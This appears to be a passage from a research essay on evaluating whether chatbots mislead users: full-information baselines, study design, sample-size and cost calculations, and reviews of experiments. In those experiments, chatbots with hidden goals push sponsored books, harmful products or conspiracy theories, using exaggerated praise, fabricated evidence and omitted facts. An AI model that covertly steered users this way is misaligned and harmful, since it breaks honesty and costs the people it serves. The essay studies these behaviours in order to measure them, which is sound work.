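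Railton's version avoids some of this by asking what the adviser would want if she were back in the actual person's position. But Railton admits that the adviser may be psychologically unable to set her own desires aside. He adds that giving people information, or even just asking about their preferences, can disturb the preferences we hope to observe. This is a problem for asking users to choose again once they are informed, even when there are only a few facts to tell them.

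Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account works better for means than for ends. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because they restore his health, which he already wants. Zhuang contrasts him with a miserable traveller who doesn't know there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose the traveller has no feeling for music, but his fully informed self has become a fan. It is hard to see why that would make the festival good for the traveller as he is now.

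Learning facts about a product can change what people want as well as how they try to get it. Suppose a supermarket's chatbot recommends sausages to a shopper who asks for a cheap dinner. If she had watched a film about slaughterhouses first, she might have bought lentils. The film might be accurate and relevant, but she may have avoided such films for years because she doesn't want to think about the subject. Counting her purchase as a departure from her full-information choice would mean penalizing the chatbot for respecting her wishes.

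### Asking for less than full information

Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati might accept a standard that asked only for what the person is capable of knowing. David Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that people have no false beliefs. In Williams's best-known example, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix tonic with petrol from a bottle he thinks contains gin. We can see that he is making a mistake without imagining his other possible lives.

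Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, derives another limit from Railton's own definition. What my informed self can reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably convey to me. This fits the honest-message baseline well. If no message of reasonable length could have conveyed to the lawyer what nursing would be like, a chatbot's failure to tell her is not evidence of dishonesty.

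For an evaluation of honesty, "full" information can therefore mean the decision-relevant facts that

- the system had, in its instructions, its database or the conversation, and
- the user would have wanted to know before choosing.

The processor problem meets both conditions. The slaughterhouse film fails the second condition for this shopper, but it would meet it for a shopper who had asked how the animals were treated.

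Evaluators need to be careful about when and how they ask users what they would have wanted to know. If the evaluator asks after revealing a fact, nearly everyone may say they wanted it, especially if not knowing it cost them money. Asking beforehand about a specific fact can give it away. The evaluator can instead ask about kinds of facts before the conversation, for example by asking a laptop buyer whether she cares if the laptop runs her course's software.

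Limiting the standard to facts the system had also creates a loophole. The laptop shop could delete the processor problem from its database, and the chatbot would then pass even though students kept buying the wrong machine. It makes sense to report two losses, one against every fact the evaluator knows and one against the facts available to the system. If only the first is large, the problem lies with the shop's records or the chatbot's ignorance, and customers still need protection from it.

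### More than one acceptable choice

A shorter list of facts doesn't help the cancer patient, because the survival figures and the death figures contain the same facts. In her case, an evaluator can instead accept more than one choice as informed. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for a person, and a reader of Gwern's post suggested treating two lives as incomparable when different informed versions of someone disagree about them. The patient then departs from her informed choices only if she picks something she wouldn't pick under any fair presentation.

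The evaluator can also report the result for each presentation separately. Suppose two informed groups choose radiation at the rates Tversky and Kahneman reported, and a third group talks to a hospital's chatbot. For each presentation, the minimum departure rate is the difference between the share of the chatbot group that chooses radiation and the share of the informed group that does.

| Facts given to the informed group | Informed people who choose radiation | Minimum departure rate if 40% of chatbot users choose it | Minimum if 70% do |
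|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers who survive | 18% | 22% | 52% |
| Numbers who die | 44% | 4% | 26% |

If 40% of the chatbot's users choose radiation, the evaluator's verdict depends heavily on how the figures were presented, but if 70% do, the chatbot does badly under either presentation. Since 18% of people choose radiation after reading about survival and 44% after reading about deaths, at most 62% would choose it under at least one presentation. So in the 70% case, at least 8% of the chatbot's users chose radiation when they would have chosen surgery under both. That minimum rises to 26% if everyone who picks radiation after reading about survival would also pick it after reading about deaths, which seems likely.

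If the standard accepts several choices, a seller can steer users toward the one it prefers. A radiation clinic's chatbot could give every patient mortality figures without leading anyone to a choice outside the acceptable set. An evaluator would have to test for this separately, for instance by telling the same chatbot that it works for a surgical clinic and checking whether it switches to survival figures.

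### Which decisions can be scored

Despite these objections, full information works well as a standard for decisions about prices, fees and stated requirements. The user has a goal before the conversation starts, and the missing fact affects only which option achieves it. The standard works only partly for choices between medical treatments. An evaluator can say that a chatbot should have mentioned the 10 deaths in every 100 operations, but often can't say which treatment the patient should then have chosen.

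For careers, relationships and values, there may be no fully informed choice to find, but these decisions often involve specific facts whose influence an evaluator can test. Suppose a hospital's recruitment chatbot persuades a lawyer to become a nurse and leaves out a clause that makes her repay £8,000 if she quits within two years. Although nobody can calculate her loss from choosing the wrong career, an evaluator can show the same job offer to two groups of applicants, reveal the clause to only one, and compare how many in each group accept.

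## Designing the user study and paying for it

Most of the work in a user study of deception comes before participants start using the system. If the evaluator picks an unsuitable decision for them to make or explains it badly, no one can tell whether the system, the users or the instructions caused a bad choice.

In the phone company chatbot example, plan B is worth 100 to every user and plan A only 60, because A charges extra for data. An evaluator can make these payoffs real by paying each participant £1 for choosing B and 60p for choosing A.

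### From the decision to the recorded choice

The decision has to leave room for people to do both better and worse than they would without advice. In the experiment with two investment funds, about 64% of people chose the better fund without advice, so good advice could raise the share and bad advice could lower it. If only 5% of people chose the better option on their own, even a thoroughly misleading chatbot could lower that share by at most 5 percentage points.

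Next, the evaluator lists every fact that affects the payoffs and decides who will see each one. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can blame participants for a bad decision only if the participants had enough information to work out the best one. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave at least one group enough. In the paper's invented example, people use an AI's predictions to decide whether to book flights, and lose 50 cents for every mistake. They never learn how often flights are delayed, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't always work out the best decision.

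A deception study deliberately hides facts from some participants, so a wrong choice by those participants doesn't show that they reasoned badly. Everyone still needs to know the options and how their pay depends on the choice. Hullman and colleagues also recommend paying people by the same rule that will score them. If the evaluator pays a flat fee but scores choices by the value of the plan, a participant can pick a worse plan because it has a nicer name and still earn the same amount.

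Recruiting online is quick, but some recruits will be inattentive or bots. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The researchers first screened recruits with several attention and bot checks. They also disabled pasting in the chat, which makes it harder for participants to have another chatbot write their replies.

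Participants then answer comprehension questions. Greubel and colleagues excluded anyone who got a question wrong twice, a rule they had registered publicly in advance. The questions should cover the rules of the task but not the hidden facts, because asking whether plan A charges for data would give the answer away. Excluding people who misunderstand the instructions may make a chatbot look safer than it is, because they may be the easiest to mislead.

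The evaluator should assign participants to groups at random after these checks and run all groups at the same time. They then have to track who drops out, because if impatient people get annoyed with the chatbot and quit, those who remain will no longer resemble the other groups.

The length of the conversation matters too. Most participants in the fund experiment sent the chatbot only one or two messages, although they could send ten. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) required at least five exchanges. A minimum gives the chatbot more opportunity to influence people than it might get with a hurried customer.

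Finally, the participant makes a binding choice that determines her pay. It's best to record this choice before asking how much she trusted the chatbot, since the question may make her suspicious.

### What each group shows

People make mistakes even when they have all the facts, so a study needs both the calculated payoff of the best choice and a group that is given the facts. In an earlier table for the phone example, everyone with full information was assumed to choose plan B. This section's table adds a fully informed group, with invented results.

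| Condition | Share who take B | Average payoff | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice, calculated | 100% | 100 | The most anyone could earn |
| Full facts | 95% | 98 | How well people choose when nothing is hidden |
| Short honest message | 90% | 96 | How well people choose after honest advice of ordinary length |
| The tested chatbot | 60% | 84 | How well people choose after its advice |
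| No contact | 50% | 80 | How well people choose unaided |

The chatbot's decision loss of 16 now has three parts:

100 − 84 = (100 − 98) + (98 − 96) + (96 − 84), so 16 = 2 + 2 + 12.

People lose the first 2 through their own errors and the second 2 because a short message conveys less than a full explanation. The 12 is still the part that relates to honesty, provided that the honest message appears in the same chat window, comes from the same kind of system and is of similar length. Otherwise, chatting itself could cause some of the 12.

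Akbulut and colleagues used a different comparison group, which read information cards instead of talking to an AI. The cards were also written to favor one side, so the comparison shows how much more a chatbot moves people than slanted cards do. It can't show how far either group's decisions were from those they would have made with an honest account. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health studies, which may be one reason the chatbot seemed less effective there.

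### Could the user have known better?

The loss of 12 doesn't show whether a careful customer could have avoided it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare real people with an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the same information, knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case, and chooses whose answer to follow.

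Suppose a customer makes 20 choices between phone plans, first alone and then with the chatbot's recommendation, and earns £1 for each right choice. She and the chatbot agree on ten plans, and both are right. On the other ten, the chatbot is right six times and misleads her four times. She would earn £14 by always keeping her own answer and £16 by always following the chatbot. Guo and colleagues call the better of these, £16, the rational baseline. If something in the recommendations reveals which ones are misleading, a rational decision-maker would earn £20, which is the rational benchmark.

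The customer accepts eight of the ten disputed recommendations, including three of the misleading ones, and earns £16. A rational decision-maker who also had to accept eight would take the six good ones and only two bad ones, for £18. The customer's loss of £4 therefore divides equally:

- She loses £20 − £18 = £2 by following the chatbot too often, which is the reliance loss.
- She loses £18 − £16 = £2 by following it on the wrong occasions, which is the discrimination loss.

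(Guo and colleagues divide each figure by the £4 between baseline and benchmark, so both losses come to 0.5.)

Now suppose that nothing distinguishes the misleading recommendations from the good ones. The chatbot is right six times out of ten, so the rational decision-maker does best by following every recommendation, and the benchmark falls to £16. The customer did as well as anyone could have. Guo and colleagues start from the benchmark, but adding the full-information payoff of £20 makes their method useful for studying deception. The gap between that payoff and the benchmark is what even a perfect reasoner would lose after this conversation. Any gap between the benchmark and the customer's earnings comes from her own mistakes.

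This division still doesn't assign blame fairly. In the fund experiment, participants could see both sets of fees, so a perfectly rational investor would have chosen correctly whatever the chatbot said. The method therefore counts every wrong choice as the investor's own error, even though people chose wrongly far more often when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. A con artist is still to blame even if a perfectly rational victim would have seen through the trick. Comparing randomly assigned groups shows whether the system worsened users' choices, which the rational benchmark can't show because it only tests whether they could have chosen correctly.

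The two kinds of loss point to different remedies. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept its answers too often, but this caused very little of their loss. Most of it came from misjudging which answers to accept, so a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

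This method requires the evaluator to know what each person would have chosen before hearing the advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, also uses a first choice, and subtracts the share of right answers before misleading advice from the share after it. If one group falls from 64% to 35% and another from 40% to 35%, both end with the same score, but the advice did much more damage to the first. Liu adds that evaluators should also test people on good advice. In a set of art judgements, participants who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right.

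Asking for a first choice can change the second one, though. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal level of reliance on the AI, but were slightly worse at telling when to rely on it. Most customers ask a chatbot before they have made up their minds, so an evaluator might ask only half of the participants for a first choice and check whether asking makes a difference.

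Free conversation creates a further problem because no two conversations are identical, so a benchmark fitted to the data can be correct in every case through hindsight. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data they had set aside.

### Systems told to mislead and systems left alone

Instructing a chatbot to promote plan A tests its capability, meaning what it can do to people. To learn what it tends to do, an evaluator can give it the phone company's ordinary instructions and let customers ask questions. *PropensityBench* (2025) also distinguishes what models can do from what they would do, and reports that more capable models aren't necessarily safer under pressure.

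A study that orders every chatbot to mislead could give the same score to two chatbots that treat ordinary customers very differently, because most models follow instructions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured several tendencies, such as a preference for the colour red. The models differed substantially without instructions, but most of them shifted reliably when instructed to.

Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning people over to a policy, under two sets of instructions. One set told it to use manipulative tactics, and the other told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy studies, another language model judged that 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic under the first set and 8.8% under the second. The 8.8% is closer to the model's natural rate, but the model still had a hidden goal. Measuring what happens to an ordinary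 customer would require a third group whose chatbot had no side to argue for.

Tests that give the system instructions also need to record whether it obeyed. When Costello and colleagues told four models to promote conspiracy theories, three tried in 88% to 97% of conversations, but GPT-5.2 tried in only 21%. Its weak results mainly reflect how often it refused, and they are very little evidence of how persuasive it would be if it complied.

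### More than one scenario

A study with 10,000 participants and one pair of phone plans gives a precise answer, but only about that pair. The chatbot might describe data charges badly and roaming charges well, and adding participants would not reveal this. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) notes that researchers usually treat the examples they happen to use as if no others existed. A later paper, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, gives the example of the "risky shift", a supposed tendency of groups to take more risks than individuals. Almost all the research on it used a single set of problems, which turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

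If a chatbot's effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of s points, and the study uses k scenarios, the standard error of the average effect is at least s/√k, however many people take part. With s = 10 and four scenarios, this minimum is 5 points. To detect an average drop of 2 points reliably, the standard error has to be about 0.714 points, which would take (10/0.714)² ≈ 196 scenarios.

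Effects can vary widely between topics and countries. Costello and colleagues compared people whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory with people whose chatbot argued against it. The chatbots moved the two groups' beliefs about 18 points apart on a 100-point scale for theories about Area 51, and 39 points apart for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering policy, finance and health. Results in one field did not reliably predict results in the others, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US.

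Chatbots add another source of variation because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against treating one output as typical of a prompt's outputs. Live conversations avoid this problem because each participant gets new replies. An evaluator who prepares replies in advance should prepare many versions for each scenario.

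### Consent, false information and debriefing

Ordinary informed consent would ruin the experiment, because participants who knew that the chatbot might hide a data charge would look for one. Costello and colleagues gave participants a general warning that information in the study might not be accurate. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a similar study of chatbots with hidden incentives, obtained approval from an ethics board, excluded extreme and illegal harms, and revealed the incentive at the end. A general warning may make participants warier than real customers, so the study may understate the chatbot's effect. Every group should at least get the same warning.

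Collins (2025), in *The AI that wasn't*, objects to a different practice, giving participants false information about the AI itself. In some experiments, the "AI" is a set of answers the researchers wrote. In another, researchers told participants that a model was 85% accurate, when its accuracy on the full training data was 70.8%. They had picked 15 practice examples for which the 85% figure was true, but Collins points out that 15 examples are too few for anyone to distinguish the two rates.

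Experimental economists accept that researchers withhold some information from participants, but they have a strong norm against telling participants anything false, and some of their journals reject papers that break it. Collins gives two reasons for the norm. Participants who suspect a trick behave differently, which undermines the results, and people who discover that they were deceived in one study will be less trusting in the next. The second problem is serious online, where the same people take part in many studies.

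Greubel and colleagues mostly kept to this norm. They didn't reveal that the chatbot had a fund to promote, but the chatbot, the payoffs and the bank's bonus were real. Akbulut and colleagues departed further from it by inviting people to donate to non-profits that didn't exist and to stake a bonus on an investment that never took place. They also barred participants from leaving the browser window, partly so that nobody could look up the non-profits. Participants think such choices have real consequences only if they believe the story. Openly fictional products with real payoffs, like the two phone plans, avoid most of this problem. Researchers who use them still have to decide whether they may instruct a chatbot to lie on their behalf, which is one more reason to test it without such instructions where possible.

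Afterwards, the evaluator has to tell participants what happened, and can ask them to choose again with full information as part of this debriefing. If participants learn about the data charges and choose again before hearing that the chatbot had a hidden goal, the second choice reflects the facts about the plans. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants learned about the chatbot's hidden incentive before they reassessed its advice, so their new answers may also reflect how they felt about the manipulation.

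Telling people that a chatbot misled them may not be enough to remove the beliefs it gave them. Costello and colleagues corrected these beliefs in two steps. Participants first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new instance of a model, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim.

In the first study, the misleading chatbot raised belief in the chosen conspiracy theory by 13.6 points out of 100. The correction lowered it by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. (The figures don't add up exactly because the 13.6 is statistically adjusted.) In the second study, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

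This is good evidence that a thorough debriefing works, at least at first. Participants gave their last rating straight after the correction, so the false beliefs could have returned a week later. Some people may also have given the answer that the researchers obviously wanted. In a product study, a correction that overshoots could also do harm by putting people off a phone company whose other plans are good. An evaluator could check for all three problems by contacting a sample of participants again a few weeks later. It also seems fair to pay everyone whom the chatbot misled as though they had chosen plan B, which would cost 40p each.

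### How many people the study needs

Small effects take far more people to detect than large ones. Let p₁ be the share who choose well in one group and p₂ the share in the other. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the groups don't differ. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a 10-point drop from the fund experiment's 64%, n = 7.84 × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.10², or about 375. The table gives the results for other drops and the cost of paying both groups the fund experiment's average of £4.46 per person.

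| Drop from 64% | People per group | Pay for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 29 points | 43 | £380 |
| 10 points | 375 | £3,300 |
| 5 points | 1,480 | £13,200 |
| 2 points | 9,130 | £81,000 |

Halving the drop to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Greubel and colleagues had about 300 people in each group, enough to detect a drop of about 11 points. That was plenty for the 29-point effect of bad advice, but less adequate for testing whether telling people about the bank's interest helps. That test compared two groups in which the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Their results differed by 0.8 points, with a standard error of 4.0, so disclosure could have protected as many as 8 people in 100 without the study detecting it.

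### The bill

The fund experiment recruited 4,198 people and kept 3,700. At £4.46 each, those 3,700 cost about £16,500, and paying the people it excluded could have added as much as £1,200. The median participant took 14 minutes. A single two-point comparison would need 18,260 people and more than 4,000 hours of their time. Their pay would come to £81,000, not including the recruitment platform's fees. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the fund experiment, the evaluator would have to recruit about 20,700.

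Testing five models on four topics in three languages takes 60 comparisons, which at two points each would cost £4.9 million. The five models can share one honest-message group for each topic and language, which cuts the total to about £2.9 million. But at the usual 5% threshold, about three of the 60 comparisons would falsely indicate deception if every chatbot were honest. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would more than double the number of people needed.

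A developer may also replace its model before the study ends, and then the evaluator has to start again. Cost is a large advantage of automated tests and the main reason to use simulated users instead of people. Running a language model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, while participants' pay does not fall.

### Ways to spend less

An evaluator can save money by collecting several choices from each person. Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with 200 people who make 20 choices each, for 4,000 observations. These provide less information than one choice from each of 4,000 people, because someone who chooses well once will probably choose well again. If any two choices by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then m choices provide as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, each person's 20 choices are equivalent to about 4.2 independent ones,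 so the 200 people count as roughly 830. The evaluator also has to pay for the time each person spends on the 19 extra conversations.

The study needs fewer people if each person uses both the tested chatbot and the honest one, for different decisions and in random order, because differences in skill between people then cancel out. If a person's two choices have a correlation of 0.3, detecting a two-point drop takes about 6,400 people with two conversations each, instead of 18,260 people with one. But someone who catches the first chatbot hiding a charge will be on her guard with the second.

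Adjusting statistically for differences between participants can also make estimates more precise, though often not by much. Greubel and colleagues adjusted for age, education, financial literacy and other characteristics, which reduced the standard error of one main estimate from 3.6 to 3.4 points. With that adjustment, they could have matched the unadjusted precision with about a tenth fewer participants. A participant's choice before the chat would probably predict her final choice much better than these characteristics do, if asking for it doesn't change how she behaves.

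The evaluator can also plan to stop early. Suppose the study has 1,480 people per group, enough to detect a five-point drop, but the chatbot actually causes a 29-point drop. A check after 150 people per group would almost certainly reveal it, even with a false-alarm threshold of one in a thousand. The evaluator has to fix the number of checks and their thresholds in advance, because checking five times at the ordinary 5% threshold and stopping at the first positive result will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time.

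Sometimes it makes sense to spend the same money on fewer people, with more at stake for each. For £16,500, an evaluator could pay 3,700 people £4.46 each and detect a drop of about 4.5 points between two groups, or pay 1,100 people £15 each and detect a drop of about 8 points. The second study would miss smaller effects, but its participants would have more reason to read the small print. The evaluator could also make only one choice in ten count and multiply its payoff by ten, which raises the stakes without raising the average cost.

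None of this is enough when a chatbot misleads people only occasionally. If it does so in one conversation out of 50, and each time lowers the chance of a good choice by 30 percentage points, the average drop is 0.6 points. Detecting that directly would take about 100,000 people per group. It's much cheaper to search a large number of transcripts for misleading replies and measure the effect of those replies on about 40 people per group. Multiplying the frequency of misleading replies by their effect gives an estimate of the average drop. But somebody has to identify the misleading replies by reading them, and any that look harmless won't be tested on participants.

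## Experiments in which chatbots steered choices

Several research teams have measured how far AI systems can move people's choices. Most measured steering, which means moving users towards a particular option whether or not it is worse for them. A chatbot that persuades a reader to choose a particular novel has steered her, but it has misled her only if she would have picked something else with all the facts. Greubel and colleagues could distinguish steering from misleading because one of their investment funds was certain to pay more. Few of the other experiments had an option that was known to be better.

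### How far people moved

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly marked some of the books they saw as sponsored, one fifth in total, but most participants did not know this.

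One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The neutral chatbot also listed the sponsored book first but showed the catalogue's description of every book. The promoting chatbot had instructions to push people strongly towards sponsored books without revealing this. Three weeks later, Salvi and colleagues ran two more groups. One got a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the other got a chatbot with instructions to promote books too subtly for anyone to notice.

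| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Kept it after the debriefing | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 11.7% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
| Promoting chatbot | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Promoting chatbot with labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 39.9% |
| Subtly promoting chatbot | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 14.6% |

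Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not detectably change how often people chose sponsored books. Chatbots that promoted those books more than doubled the rate, and the effect was similar across the five models.

Sabour and colleagues found a comparable shift among people who talked to an AI agent with a hidden goal. Their study covered emotional problems and three shopping tasks, such as choosing a fitness tracker. In the shopping tasks, participants read about a hypothetical customer's needs and budget, rated four options, talked to an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the participant's choice. One option met the customer's needs within the budget. The others were a product that didn't exist, an expensive one with unnecessary features, and a cheap one whose subscription fees would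 eventually exceed the budget.

In the shopping tasks, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases after talking to the agent with a hidden goal, compared with 28.3% after talking to a neutral agent. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) These figures include switches from one harmful option to another, so they don't show how many people the agent moved from a good option to a harmful one.

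People's final choices are a more useful measure. Adding up the paper's categories shows that 48.4% of final choices were the best option with the neutral agent, compared with 14.9% with the agent that had a hidden goal. For the emotional problems, the figures were 65.8% and 36.9%. Each group had about 40 people who made three choices each, so these percentages are fairly rough.

Akbulut and colleagues also asked people to act on their new opinions. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their plan. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements and could give up part of a bonus for a trial of one of them. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate.

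In finance and policy, Gemini 3 Pro changed more opinions than slanted information cards did. In finance it also led more people to stake their bonus, and in policy it led more people to sign a petition. The health results were mixed. When the model was told not to deceive anyone, it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

AI systems can also influence people's choices without being instructed to. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either customer reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review. The article reports this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.

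The result applies to an unusual kind of summary, because the researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive. The models changed the tone in 26.5% of all the summaries, but an earlier version of the research, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that drastic changes are rare. In that version, a language model labelled 1,000 electronics reviews and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. Depending on the model that wrote them, 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one.

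If 2% of summaries raise the purchase rate by 32 points, they raise the average rate by only about 0.6 points. The most common change in these summaries was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy.

### Labels and manipulative tactics

The warning and labels told readers that the promoting chatbot had a reason to favour certain books, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without labels. The difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4. Promotion without labels had raised the rate by 39 points over the search page, so not knowing about the sponsorship probably explains less than half of that effect.

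However, some people may not have taken in the labels, since only 39.9% of the group with labels said afterwards they had noticed any bias. In some conversations, the chatbot also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The promoting chatbot relied little on outright falsehoods. Salvi and colleagues found that demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. The largest difference was in superlatives and emotional language, which were 96 points more common for sponsored books. Claims that a book suited the reader's tastes were 65 points more common. The chatbot also played down the other books. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for them, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to be interested were 42 points more common. These two tactics were the strongest predictors of whether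 someone chose a sponsored book, but they may not have caused those choices, because the chatbot's tactics could also depend on how the reader was responding.

The number of manipulative tactics a chatbot uses does not always predict how much it influences people. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, Gemini's replies contained manipulative tactics more than three times as often when it was told to manipulate people as when it was told not to deceive them, but the researchers detected no difference in opinions, petitions or donations between the two conditions. In finance and health, instructions to manipulate did increase some kinds of opinion change, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy studies.

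Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had disparaged other people. This doesn't prove that appealing to guilt makes a chatbot less persuasive, since the chatbot may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers' list of eight tactics also didn't include omitting relevant facts, so the laptop shop's chatbot, which never mentioned the problem with the processor, could have scored zero.

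Sabour and colleagues gave a third agent the hidden goal and a list of eleven psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and invented evidence. It was no better at steering people than the agent with only the goal. In the shopping tasks, people who talked to the third agent switched to a harmful option in 59.6% of cases.

Invented evidence had a larger effect in a study of written arguments. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) divided 602 people into ten groups. Eight groups read messages that each used a single deceptive strategy, one read messages that combined three, and one read messages that used only facts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the messages, which were 250 to 300 words long and covered subjects such as lab-grown meat and self-driving cars. Each person read five messages that supported their existing view and five that opposed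 it, and rated their agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale before and after each one.

Messages with fabricated or selectively presented evidence moved readers in the intended direction 69.7% of the time when the messages opposed the reader's view and 35.2% of the time when they supported it. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since someone who already agrees completely can't agree more strongly.

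The comparison with the factual messages is more informative. Yeo and colleagues report that when messages opposed the reader's view, only two of the eight strategies changed opinions significantly more than facts alone did. These were using fabricated or selective evidence, and keeping a claim vague while challenging the reader to prove it false. Without the factual group, the researchers might have blamed deception for opinion changes that honest messages would also have produced.

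People could be persuaded by evidence they didn't believe. In a follow-up study with ten participants, one dismissed a statistic as "too absurdly high" but still found the argument plausible without the numbers.

### Satisfied customers

Salvi and colleagues offered every participant $1 instead of the chosen book. If promotion had led people to choose books they didn't want, they should have been willing to take the money. Of those who had used the promoting chatbot, 37.6% kept their book, compared with 33.1% of those who had used the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the chatbot had created genuine conviction.

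But this test compares the chosen book only with a dollar. Suppose a reader would value the promoted thriller at $3 and a history book she passed over at $6. She would keep the thriller rather than take the dollar, despite a decision loss of $3. The offer also shows how little was at stake for most people. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet more than 60% of every group preferred the dollar.

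After a debriefing that identified the sponsored books, participants could choose again between the book and the dollar. Among those who had kept their book, 26 of the 152 who had used the promoting chatbot now took the dollar, compared with 10 of the 133 who had used the search page.

This resembles an informed re-choice, but people learned only the purpose of the experiment from the debriefing and nothing new about the books' contents. People in the group with labels could already see which books were sponsored, yet the share who kept their book fell by 5 points. Resentment therefore seems a more likely explanation than new information. People also couldn't choose any of the other books the second time.

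Most of Sabour and colleagues' participants were satisfied too. In the shopping tasks, 86.8% of those who talked to the agent with a hidden goal found it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. Only 13.2% of the hidden-goal group mentioned any sign that the agent was trying to influence them, although the researchers hadn't asked about this directly.

### Which results show deception

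Akbulut and colleagues' results show that people's choices were steered, but not that they got worse, because the tasks had no right answer. A cautious investor may sensibly prefer the steady fund, and someone who sleeps badly may accept feeling groggy in the morning in exchange for a stronger supplement. Some of the actions they measured could have been good for participants. People who staked their bonus believed that it might double, stay the same or halve. If all three outcomes had been equally likely, a staked dollar would have returned about $1.17 on average. Another measure was whether people requested a consultation with a professional adviser, who might have corrected any bad advice from the chatbot.

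Sabour and colleagues' shopping tasks provide better evidence of deception, because the customer's stated needs and budget determined the best option. People failed to choose the best option in 85.1% of cases after talking to the agent with a hidden goal, compared with 51.6% after talking to the neutral agent, so the hidden goal accounts for only 33.5 percentage points. Participants had no money at stake and were choosing for an imaginary customer.

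In the San Diego experiment, the original reviews served as a better-informed baseline, since a summary should convey what the reviewer thought. But a review is only one customer's opinion, and if that customer got a faulty headset, the people who read a misleadingly positive summary may have made the better choice. Nobody had told the models to sell anything, and several of them were small or old, so the changes in tone may have been simple errors.

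Yeo and colleagues had an honest-message baseline, but they measured agreement with claims about public issues, and nobody had to make a decision.

| Study | Compared with | Did it establish the informed choice? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Search page and neutral chatbot | No, although random sponsorship gives a clue | Strong steering, with unknown harm |
| Sabour and colleagues, shopping | Neutral agent | Yes, for a hypothetical customer | Movement towards worse options, probably through misleading advice |
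| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | Neutral agent | No, the researchers judged which option was best | Steering |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Slanted information cards | No | Steering |
| UC San Diego | Original reviews | Partly | Drastic changes in tone affected what people said they would buy |
| Yeo and colleagues | Factual messages | No, because nobody made a decision | Two deceptive strategies changed opinions more than facts did |

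### The group that would have settled it

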